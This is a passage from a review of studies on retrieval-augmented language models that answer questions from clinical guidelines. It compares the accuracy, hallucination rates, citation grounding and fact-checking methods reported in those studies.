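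In the hepatitis study, the instructions were added only after the text was already in the prompt, so their effect alone is unknown. Tarabanis and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from how each model reworded the question. They also used a different answer prompt with retrieval than without it. The problem is greater in Ferber and colleagues' later work, where accuracy on 20 cancer cases rose from 30.3% for GPT-4 alone to 87.2% for an agent that could search guidelines and use several other tools. Retrieval surely contributed, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

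A prompt can also help one model but not another. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, expected retrieval to improve ten models' answers on preventing a heart infection, but found no significant gain. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, respond that such results describe the whole "prompted system", including the wording, the search settings and the model. The same caveat applies to studies that favour retrieval.

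When a study compares different models, differences between the models are another source of error. In one early test, a model with guideline text scored 34% higher than other models. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) reran the comparison to avoid this error, testing each base model with and without retrieval. The German neurovascular study also used the same model for both conditions when it measured GPT-4o-mini's gain, but the clinicians in the NICE study scored only answers produced with retrieval.

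Many tests also draw their questions from the indexed guideline, so it always contains the answer, but it may not cover what real users ask. For example, retrieval might add 24 points when the guideline covers the question, as the raw text did for hepatitis C, and have no effect otherwise. If the guideline covers 60% of doctors' questions, the overall gain is 0.6 × 24, or 14.4 points. If irrelevant passages instead lower accuracy by 5 points on the other 40%, the gain falls to 12.4 points.

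One remedy is to separate questions taken from the searched documents from questions taken from other sources. RSNA's *Enhancing LLM Performance with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a radiology test of five models that searched about 3,600 journal articles. Most of the questions came from exam-preparation material, and a separate group came directly from the articles. If retrieval greatly improves accuracy only on the questions from the articles, the system can find information in its own collection but may help little with other questions.

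A cleaner test would have one model answer every question with and without retrieved passages. The instructions would be the same both times and would name the guideline to follow. The test should also include some questions that the guideline does not answer. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect gains as large as those in the hepatitis and oncology studies, but detecting a gain the size of the pooled estimate could require more than the 449 questions in the cardiology test.

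## The case that retrieval adds little or does harm

A retriever returns its best matches even when none is good, and a model tends to use the passages in its prompt. Critics argue that models use poor passages often enough to cancel much of the benefit of retrieval. The strongest models also have the least to gain, because they can already answer many clinical questions correctly from training.

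### What 18 medical experts found

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this view. They built a retrieval system from the components most often used in medical studies, with MedCPT as the retriever, and had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 questions with and without it. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half were case descriptions from preparation material for the US medical licensing exam. The retriever searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines together and returned 16 passages per question.

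The team listed the facts that a good answer to each question had to contain. A passage counted as relevant only if it supported one of those facts, so a passage about the right disease could still count as irrelevant. Nine experts judged the passages and citations, and nine others, all residents or clinical fellows, judged the answers. They made 80,502 judgements in the November 2025 version of the study.

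Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages was relevant. Passages retrieved for exam cases were relevant less often (16%) than those for patients' questions (28%), which the team attributes to the many details in a long case description. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the essential facts. In a 2026 revision this figure is 41%, but the 22% and 31% figures are almost unchanged, so the team probably changed how it counted the facts. The figures below come from the revision.

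Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models then cited were relevant (41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama). Both models also failed to cite many relevant passages, so the passages GPT-4o cited supported only 31% of the essential facts, and those Llama cited supported only 22%. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage, and the team was unable to verify the existence of 77% of those it checked.

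With retrieval, both models did worse on every measure:

| Change with retrieval, in points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that included every essential fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Essential facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Accuracy on 308 exam questions | −0.6 | −3.6 |

The largest drop was in GPT-4o's answers, where the share that passed fell from 68% to 62%. This result needs some caution because the difference is 12 answers out of 200, which chance could produce, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. The experts also agreed less about factuality than about anything else they judged, with agreement of 0.51 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give) compared with 0.93 for tracing citations to passages. Still, ten changes in the same direction make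 it hard to argue that this system helped.

The judgements also show where the losses came from. This table gives the percentage of essential facts that the answers included, depending on what happened to the passage that supported each fact:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
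| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

When the retriever missed a fact, the models left out information they had included when answering without retrieval. The calculation for *When Cases Get Rare* assumed that a model does equally well in both situations, but these figures suggest that it can do worse after a miss.

These figures also give a rough idea of how good a retriever has to be. GPT-4o gained 3.1 points on facts with a cited passage and lost 1.7 on facts the retriever missed. If it cited every supporting passage it received, it would break even once the retriever covered 1.7 / (3.1 + 1.7), or 35%, of the essential facts. Llama gained 5.2 points and lost 7.3, so it would need 58%. The retriever covered 41%, so GPT-4o might have gained slightly overall if it had cited them all.

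Some of the errors are easy to trace to the retrieved passages. GPT-4o classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal without retrieval but as abnormal with it, apparently because a passage on a different situation gave 25 as the upper limit. The same error could easily occur with a guideline threshold that applies only to certain patients. When asked whether people can catch poison ivy from one another, Llama described a comic-book character because the retriever had returned passages about the DC Comics villain and a 1992 film.

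*Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, an earlier study of eye care, found a similar loss. Health professionals rated answers to 100 consumer questions. Accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23 out of 5 with retrieval (p = 0.035), while completeness fell by less, and not significantly. The system retrieved from a collection of 67,787 documents, only 24 of which were guidelines.

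### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two points where the system had failed. To find better passages, they had the language model first answer the question and explain its reasoning, then used that response as the search query. A doctor's question about an eGFR of 25 might become a paragraph that mentions chronic kidney disease and SGLT-2 inhibitors, which gives the retriever more to match. A wrong first answer, however, may retrieve passages that support the same mistake.

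To remove irrelevant passages, researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on experts' judgements of whether 3,200 passages were relevant. It reads the question and one passage and outputs "Yes" or "No". GPT-4o, used as a filter without this training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The trained filter kept 66%, which still meant losing a third of the useful text. Of the passages it kept, 59% were relevant, so the model answering the question received far less irrelevant text.

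These are Llama-3.1-8B's accuracies on five sets of exam questions in the November 2025 version, with up to 32 passages in the prompt:

| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
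| MedXpertQA (specialist level) | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest gain over no retrieval was 12 points on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval without the repairs had already added 9.2 of them. The repairs made a much bigger difference on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and repaired retrieval raised it by 6.8. Neither repair gave consistent gains without the other. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA but nothing on the other three datasets, where it was already accurate.

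The team also tried BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the free model that did well on the NICE guidelines, in place of MedCPT. No retriever was best on all five sets, but filtering and rewriting helped with each retriever. For a broad collection like this one, those two steps would probably help more than a better embedding model.

The revision extends the test to nine language models. All nine had higher average accuracy with the repaired system than with ordinary retrieval, but the two most accurate models did no better with it than without retrieval. Smaller models also benefited outside exams. Across 2,019 dermatology records, the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right diagnosis first rose by 10.5 percentage points with the repaired system.

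### Better retrieval without better answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Decision-Making in Emergency Care* tested retrieval from guidelines. The researchers gave Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023, 100 German cases in cardiology and gastroenterology and compared dense with sparse retrieval. Dense retrieval was faster and better at identifying the relevant guidelines. But physicians rated the answers with retrieval no more accurate or usable than Mixtral's answers without it.

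Part of this result may arise because finding the right guideline is easier than finding the right recommendation in it. The researchers also link errors and clumsy language in the answers to automatic chunking, so the model may have received the right text in a damaged form. A stronger model might have handled the damaged text better, but it would also have depended less on retrieved text.

The retrieval result also bears on the dispute over BM25. In the German neurovascular study, BM25 performed about as well as the best embedding models on questions a language model had written from the chunks. Here the queries were clinical cases, also in German, and keyword search did worse. This makes it more likely that the wording of the questions helped BM25 in the neurovascular study, and less likely that German was the main reason for its performance.

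### Wrong examples in the prompt

A passage can also be relevant and wrong. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, tested what happens then, using five language models, three retrievers and 11 datasets. Their systems retrieved solved examples from each dataset's training portion, and the team deliberately gave some of those examples the wrong labels. These are F1 scores for the best system on three tasks:

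| Retrieved examples | Finding social factors in patient records | Judging whether a conclusion follows from a text | Extracting drug side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 63.2 | 26.8 |
| All labels correct | 81.4 | 91.2 | 45.7 |
| 20% wrong | 75.5 | 87.6 | 45.1 |
| 80% wrong | 13.3 | 60.1 | 30.1 |
| All wrong | 0 | 58.5 | 40.0 |

On the patient records, the model followed the wrong labels so closely that its score fell to zero, from almost 75 without examples. On the side-effect task, however, even examples with entirely wrong labels were better than none, probably because they showed the model what form the output should take. In a separate test of whether models could recognise misleading examples, the detection rate was below 30% on seven of eight datasets and zero on two.

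Li and colleagues reduced the damage by having GPT-4 correct the retrieved examples before the model used them. When all the labels were wrong, this raised the score on the second task in the table from 58.5 to 72.8, which is better than using no examples but far below the 91.2 with correct examples.

Guideline text is seldom wrong in this way, but it can be out of date or right for a different patient. If a collection still contains NICE's old advice to start type 2 diabetes treatment with metformin alone, retrieving it would be similar to putting a mislabelled example in the prompt, and these results suggest that many models would follow it.

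The benchmark also included MedMCQA, where retrieval lowered the scores of four of the five models. Phi-4, the most accurate of them, fell from 66.2 to 35.5 with the best of the three retrievers. The system retrieved other exam questions, which rarely contain the fact that a new question asks about, and Li and colleagues suspect that this narrow collection caused the lower scores. The result suggests that retrieving unsuitable text can reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about retrieval from guidelines.

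### Mistakes that retrieval cannot correct

Retrieval supplies facts, so it helps most when a model's mistakes come from missing facts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests that many mistakes have other causes. The researchers tested 11 models on seven tasks, and physicians examined the false statements that remained. Between 64% and 72% came from errors in reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. Asking models to reason step by step reduced false statements in 86% of comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%.

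Overlooking the 14-day limit on the clot-dissolving treatment would be an example of the same problem with guidelines. But the study's tasks did not measure how well models recall one organization's current recommendations. Gaps in knowledge, or confusion about which guideline to follow, clearly mattered in the hepatitis C study, where providing the raw guideline text raised accuracy considerably.

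Strong general models also do well against products that retrieve information. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on 1,000 test items than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools for clinicians. The version published in *Nature Medicine* reached the same conclusion using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

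UpToDate replied that the sample was too limited and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard (quoted in Spichak, 2026). The study also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the clinical tools may run on weaker language models than the ones that beat them, and nobody tested the same model with and without the tools' sources.

In a Google Research study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that turns guidelines and other evidence into advice for doctors. An LLM judge, calibrated against physicians' ratings, decided whether plans from several Gemini models followed that advice. Letting the models search the web raised the share of plans that did by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while having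 a model combine several of its own attempts raised it by 2.2 points.

### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

A system could skip retrieval and chunking, which can miss or damage passages, and give the model the entire guideline. Every recommendation would then appear under its own heading, so the model could identify, for instance, which of NICE's three identical sentences on metformin applies to people with heart failure. The hepatitis C system worked this way, with very good results.

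The token count is manageable for one guideline. An average NICE guideline takes up roughly 12,800 tokens, assuming about four tokens for every three words. That is at least twice as many as ten retrieved chunks. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* reports an average of 3,400 input tokens per query for a retrieval system over 170,000 biomedical abstracts. Some guidelines are much longer than average, and Lewis and colleagues mention NICE guidelines of over a hundred pages.

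Vach and colleagues suggest that longer prompts and prompt caching may make retrieval obsolete for a small number of documents. With caching, the provider stores the processed guideline so the system doesn't have to process it in full again for each question. Caching works best when many users ask about the same text. The two German guidelines alone would need a very long prompt, since their 770 chunks come to about 200,000 or 600,000 tokens, depending on which of the two chunk sizes the team gives is right.

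Whole collections, such as the 300 NICE guidelines, are too large to fit in most models' context windows. A collection for a single specialty can be just as large. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes 305 eye-care guidelines that average 23 pages, or about 7,000 pages in all. The system therefore has to choose a guideline first, which is itself retrieval, though choosing among 300 documents should be easier than choosing among 10,195 chunks.

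More text can also make it harder for a model to find the right line, and shortening a document seems to help even when someone has already picked the correct one. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models either the full BMJ article on a condition or a condensed, structured excerpt from it, and the models consistently did worse with the full article. The comparison may favour the excerpts somewhat, because the judge's criteria were also structured extracts from the articles.

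The closest direct comparison with retrieval used patient records. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) gave four Qwen2.5 models either a patient's complete notes, up to about 131,000 tokens, or chunks chosen by hybrid search and a reranker. Retrieval did better overall, in line with the record benchmark described at the start, but did worse on questions that required following a patient's history over time.

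Some questions about guidelines are of that kind. Choosing the next treatment after two diabetes drugs have failed may require several recommendations from different sections, and a retriever may return only one of them. Retrieval is better suited to finding a single recommendation, such as the one for an eGFR of 20 to 30. None of these studies used clinical guidelines to compare retrieved chunks with the full text, so a hospital that uses only a few guidelines should try both.

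### Would a guideline index do better?

The main objection to Kim and colleagues' study is that it tested only one retriever, on a mixed collection of some 55 million passages. Guidelines, including NICE's, made up about 723,000 of these, or 1.3%. A system that searches only guidelines could not return non-medical results such as a film about Poison Ivy. In the cardiology study, which searched guidelines and textbooks, all 14 models scored higher with retrieval, although the best model gained little.

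A curated index also makes retrieval itself far more accurate. On the NICE guidelines, Voyage-3-Large found the right chunk among its first ten results for 98.5% of questions, well above the 35% and 58% at which GPT-4o and Llama would break even. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a percentage of questions and the break-even points are percentages of facts. More importantly, every NICE test question had an answer in the collection. When the collection has no answer, as with many questions about doses, even an excellent retriever leaves the model in the same situation that caused the harm in the expert evaluation.

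Filtering is the natural remedy for that case, because a filter can reject every retrieved passage and leave the model to answer alone or decline. Filtering reversed much of the loss for small models, but it adds a step for every passage. The trained version also needed thousands of expert judgements, and a hospital would have to collect new ones if its guidelines differ much from the passages in that study.

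The claim that strong models already know the answers holds best for stable, widely published medicine, which is what exams mostly test. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested models on 630 scenarios built from recently revised BMJ advice. Web search improved adherence to the new recommendations by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 on the main set, and supplying the right article directly improved it much more. Strong models also gain a great deal from retrieval when the subject is rare. In *When Cases Get Rare*, one retrieved case report raised the accuracy of nine models by 18 to 26 points, and GPT-5.2, the most accurate without retrieval, gained about as much as the others.

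Finding the right guideline depends on what the doctor types. When Bergamaschi and colleagues had the system find the right article itself, it had more trouble with patients whose symptoms did not yet point to a particular disease. Almost any retriever will find the right guideline for "type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 25", but "tired and losing weight" could match dozens.

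## The case that the main gain is fewer fabrications and answers that can be checked

Some researchers accept that retrieval adds little accuracy to a strong model but still recommend it for two reasons. A model with the guideline in its prompt is less likely to invent a threshold or a recommendation grade. It can also cite the passage that supports each statement, so a doctor can check the answer without searching a 150-page document. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* argues that any gain in accuracy may shrink as models improve, but that tracing a recommendation to a particular version of a guideline will always be useful.

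These benefits don't always occur together, because an answer can contain nothing invented but give no source, or be wrong despite a perfect citation.

### The German oral cancer study

The same paper reports the most direct test of this view, which used the AWMF guideline for mouth cancer. Experts wrote 50 questions, of which 22 asked for facts, 17 asked about the grade or strength of a recommendation, and 11 required a clinical decision. Two reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline.

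Five language models answered the questions with and without retrieved text, under the same instructions. The retrieval system combined BM25 with the embedding model bge-m3, reranked the first 20 chunks and put five in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as LLM judge, scored each answer against the reference from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations. The team defined these as claims that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics. The judge's prompt left out which model had written each answer and whether the model had used retrieval.

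| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
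| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| **All five** | | | **0.64 (0.47 to 0.80)** | **42% → 4%** |

The gains in accuracy for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, but their hallucinations fell about as steeply as those of the weaker models. The number of flagged GPT-5 answers fell from 14 to 2 out of 50.

Strong models also had less room to improve. GPT-5 could gain at most 0.82 points before reaching the maximum score of 5, and it gained 37% of that. Mistral could gain up to 1.60 points and gained 59% of that. The maximum score therefore explains part of the difference in improvement between strong and weak models, but probably not all of it.

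Recall@5 was 92%, so the retriever missed the right text for about four of the 50 questions. When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its average accuracy score rose from 4.44 to 4.96, a gain of 26 points in total, and the judge flagged no hallucinations. Four misses would account for only 16 of those points even if each answer had received the lowest score. DeepSeek must have lost the rest on questions where the retriever had found the right text, perhaps because the other chunks made its answers worse or because a 400-token chunk held only part of the section.

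The team repeated the test on 25 new questions about the same guideline. Accuracy rose by 1.11 points on average, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. On 20 questions from a second German guideline, on jaw damage caused by certain bone drugs, accuracy rose by 1.07 points, and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%.

Results on the new questions about the oral cancer guideline weaken the premise that strong models gain little accuracy. DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, and both gains were significant. The experts selected these questions from the guideline's recommendations, so the answers may have depended more on its exact content.

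Hospitals can get these results without a commercial product. GPT-5 scored 4.48 with the team's openly published system and 4.58 with OpenAI's tool for building a chatbot around a document, a difference that was not significant.

### Doubts about the fall from 42% to 4%

Three surgeons also rated the answers. To hide which ones had used retrieval, the team used software to remove every citation and every reference to the supplied text. The surgeons then guessed, for each of 500 answers, whether the model had seen the guideline, and 98.5% of their guesses were right. An expert who expects retrieval to help may give higher scores to answers that used it, so the average gain of 0.61 points in the surgeons' ratings is weak support for the judge's 0.64.

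The experts may have been able to tell from length which answers used retrieval. Answers averaged 264 words with retrieval and 484 without, and the answer with retrieval was longer in only 4% of pairs. The team suggests that experts also recognised these answers because they were better grounded and more complete. If so, editing the answers would not make a blinded comparison of whole answers possible.

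The LLM judge may share the surgeons' bias. Its scores agreed closely with those of the same three surgeons (95.7% were within one point), which shows that the judge used the scale as they did, but not that either was right. LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, but that bias does not explain the result, because the shorter answers scored higher. After adjustment for length, the gain in accuracy was still 0.48 points.

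The surgeons' earlier ratings are harder to reconcile with the fall in hallucinations. In autumn 2025 they had rated 900 answers from six systems, including four of the models in the table without retrieval and OpenAI's chatbot tool with the guideline loaded. These are the shares of answers flagged for hallucination in that first round and by the judge in the later one:

| Model without retrieval | Surgeons, first round | LLM judge |
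|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.3% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.3% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 58% |

The chatbot with the guideline had a rate of 7.3%, compared with an average of 5.2% for these four, so retrieval did not reduce the rate on those ratings.

In the second round, the surgeons flagged 16.5% of all the answers they rated, with and without retrieval, and the judge flagged 18.2%, so a difference between human and machine standards does not explain the gap. The surgeons seem to have become much stricter about hallucinations between the rounds. They also became more generous about accuracy, raising the chatbot's average from 3.80 to 4.78. The paper treats the first round as background and relies on the later figures. But because the same experts produced such different rates, the 42% depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination.

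The study defined hallucination broadly enough to include any contradiction of the reference answer, so a wrong recommendation grade counted as both a hallucination and an inaccuracy. The models were instructed to give grades where possible but, as in the hepatitis C study, were not told which guideline to follow, so a guessed grade or another country's advice could count as a hallucination. The 42% is therefore better read as the share of answers with at least one false or conflicting statement, not necessarily a made-up one.

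Retrieval very probably reduced false statements in this test, because the reduction was large in all five models and appeared again with new questions and a second guideline. The true size of the reduction is uncertain. In a better check, experts would compare individual statements from the answers, in shuffled order, with the guideline, because a single statement reveals much less about the length and style of the answer it came from.

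### Groundedness and correctness

Because blinding failed, the team relies most on recall@5 and groundedness, which software can calculate without a rater. Groundedness is whether the claims or citations in an answer can be traced to the retrieved passages. It was 0% without retrieval and ranged from 51% (Qwen3) to 89% (GPT-5) with it.

The 0% was inevitable, as the paper acknowledges, because a model that received no passages cannot cite one. The figures with retrieval are more informative. Three of the five models fell below 60% even when given the passages. Kim and colleagues also found that models often cited irrelevant passages.

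Neither measure shows that the answers were right. For the doctor's question about a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 25, the retriever might return NICE's recommendation for people with an eGFR above 30. The model's answer might then be to start modified-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor, supported by a word-for-word quotation that names both drugs but leaves out the threshold.

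| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The quoted words appear in the guideline | Pass |
| The retriever supplied the passage | Pass |
| The quotation supports the model's sentence | Pass |
| The advice is right for this patient | Fail |

An answer that recommends metformin can be fully grounded and could still harm a patient who should not take it. Conversely, a model with no guideline text might correctly recommend dapagliflozin with a DPP-4 inhibitor based on its training, and that answer's groundedness would be zero.

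A citation still helps the doctor in this example only if it leads to the whole recommendation. A doctor who sees "eGFR above 30" next to the drug names can spot the mistake. A system should therefore display the heading and the condition with any quotation, even if the model quotes only the drugs.

### Copying guideline lines

One way to prevent invented text is to stop the model from writing the answer. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the model picks one guideline from a list and then receives it with every line numbered. The model returns only line numbers, and ordinary software copies those lines to the screen, so the model cannot change "consider" to "offer" or alter a dose.

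The team tried this on 96 questions about short guidelines, averaging 746 words, from a London hospital. Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper compared the answers with the guidelines. They also rated a second method, in which the model itself copied out the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely.

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
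| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The absence of major omissions is encouraging, since most of the unsafe answers in the NICE study had left something out. But the comparison does not show that using line numbers prevented major omissions. The line-number prompt called for as many relevant lines as possible, including any the model was unsure about, while the other prompt called for as few sentences as possible. Asking for more text should reduce omissions with either copying method.

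The line method worked less well on long guidelines. On full NICE guidelines, which averaged 5,224 words in this test, GPT-5-mini selected lines totalling 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor would have to search a page of text for the recommendation, which is close to the problem the system was meant to solve. The method worked better when the team first narrowed each guideline to about 800 words of relevant sections, so a good retriever still matters.

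The method eliminates invented wording, but the model can still choose real lines for the wrong patient, as in the kidney example. The claim by Ive and colleagues that it eliminates hallucination therefore holds only for wording. They also present copying as an alternative to systems that rewrite guideline text but did not test any such system, so they did not measure whether giving up free writing helps or hurts. Their tests also left out tables and flowcharts.

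### Checking quotations

A less restrictive design lets the model write its own answer but requires a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. They then used an LLM judge, given the question, the claim and its quotations, to assess whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

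These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of the claims each one made. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence a language model found elsewhere in the sections the answering model had read.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
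| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the larger models almost never invented a quotation. Their usual fault was to quote too little. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a pregnant woman should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and the purpose, not the starting date. The date may well be right, but a doctor would have to open the guideline to confirm it. The last column suggests that Opus 5 took most such details from the text it had read.

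The more serious shortfalls were claims that overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too broad a group of patients. Of the 645 claims that Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation, 40 made the first error and nine made the second. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14 and nine of 527. A doctor can catch these errors by comparing the claim with the quotation, provided the quotation includes the guideline's verb and the group of patients it covers.

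The judge's verdicts seem reliable. On a sample of 70 claims, its agreement with two human raters was high (0.86 and 0.81 out of 1), although both raters were co-authors. The results also depend on the instructions. When the team told the models that a quotation must support every point in a sentence, support improved for most models, though a gap remained.

The rules for quotations have a loophole, because a quotation with an ellipsis passes if its fragments occur in the section in the same order. Suppose a guideline says, "Offer the drug to adults without kidney disease. Do not offer it to adults with kidney disease." The quotation "Offer the drug to adults … with kidney disease" would pass, although it reverses the advice. Models seldom used ellipses (most of those tested did so in 0.1% of quotations or fewer), but a hospital could close the loophole by banning ellipses.

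Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of retrieving the right section. In their own system, a language model reads a short summary of every section and picks the relevant ones.

| Method | Sections returned | Questions with the right section among them |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 72.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 5 | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, choosing from summaries | 4.2 on average | 91.9% |
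| Claude Sonnet 5, choosing from summaries | 3.9 on average | 93.2% |

The language models did clearly better than either search method while returning fewer sections. But the only embedding model tested was OpenAI's smaller one, which also trailed in the German neurovascular study. The team gave it up to 24,000 characters at a time, so one embedding had to represent many recommendations. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the summaries and the test questions, which may have made the two easier to match. A stronger embedding model searching small chunks could have come much closer to the language models' results.

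Choosing from summaries also takes a lot of computation when the collection is large. Each summary is about 250 characters, or roughly 60 tokens, so if each of the 10,195 NICE chunks had one, the model would have to read about 600,000 tokens for each question.

### Checking each claim separately

Claim-by-claim checking, also called atomic fact-checking, doesn't rely on the model to pick its own evidence. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a version with five steps:

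1. The model answers the question with retrieved guideline text.
2. It splits the answer into single facts, typically about seven.
3. The retriever finds new chunks for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It puts the corrected facts back into the answer.

Suppose an answer to the kidney question recommends "dapagliflozin or canagliflozin with a DPP-4 inhibitor". The system would check each drug separately. A search for canagliflozin at an eGFR of 25 is more likely to expose the mistake than the original search, which had to cover the whole question.

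The team tested the system with GPT-4o on four sets of questions, and medical raters judged every fact:

| Questions | False facts detected | Alarms that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to develop the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
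| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Checking improved more answers than it made worse in every set, even though the first answers already used retrieval. But on new questions, it missed about half of the false facts. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's summary comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for development. On the real cancer cases, GPT-4o detected 25% of hallucinations. These rates are based on very few examples, because hallucinations made up no more than 2% of the facts in any of the four sets.

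The 50% improvement on real cases also needs confirmation, because one scientist, supervised by the physician who had designed the prompts, rated those answers. Four blinded physicians rated the 60 new questions, where the improvement was 10%. Real cases are more complicated and leave more to correct, so some of the difference is probably genuine.

Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as just answering, and a simpler method sometimes worked better. On a separate benchmark of guideline questions, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from criticising and revising its own answer. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.4 points from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-criticism, probably because it lacked the knowledge to detect its own mistakes. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers therefore has the most to gain from checking claims against the guideline.

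### When the checker is wrong

A checker can also reject correct statements. Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 cardiology claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged in answers written by the larger GPT-5.4 without retrieval. Only 284 of the flagged claims (47%) were real errors. The checker had wrongly flagged another 235, which agreed with the guideline.

False alarms can cause errors when the system acts on them. After the team grouped repeated flags, it found that the checker had rejected 75 correct claims and that rewriting had turned 15 of them into errors. The corrections had introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the checker was still flagging at the end.

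The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Better retrieval helped a little. When each chunk held one recommendation and the search was limited to the right guideline and section, three runs caught 47 of the 59 distinct errors, compared with 42 when chunks held whole tables.

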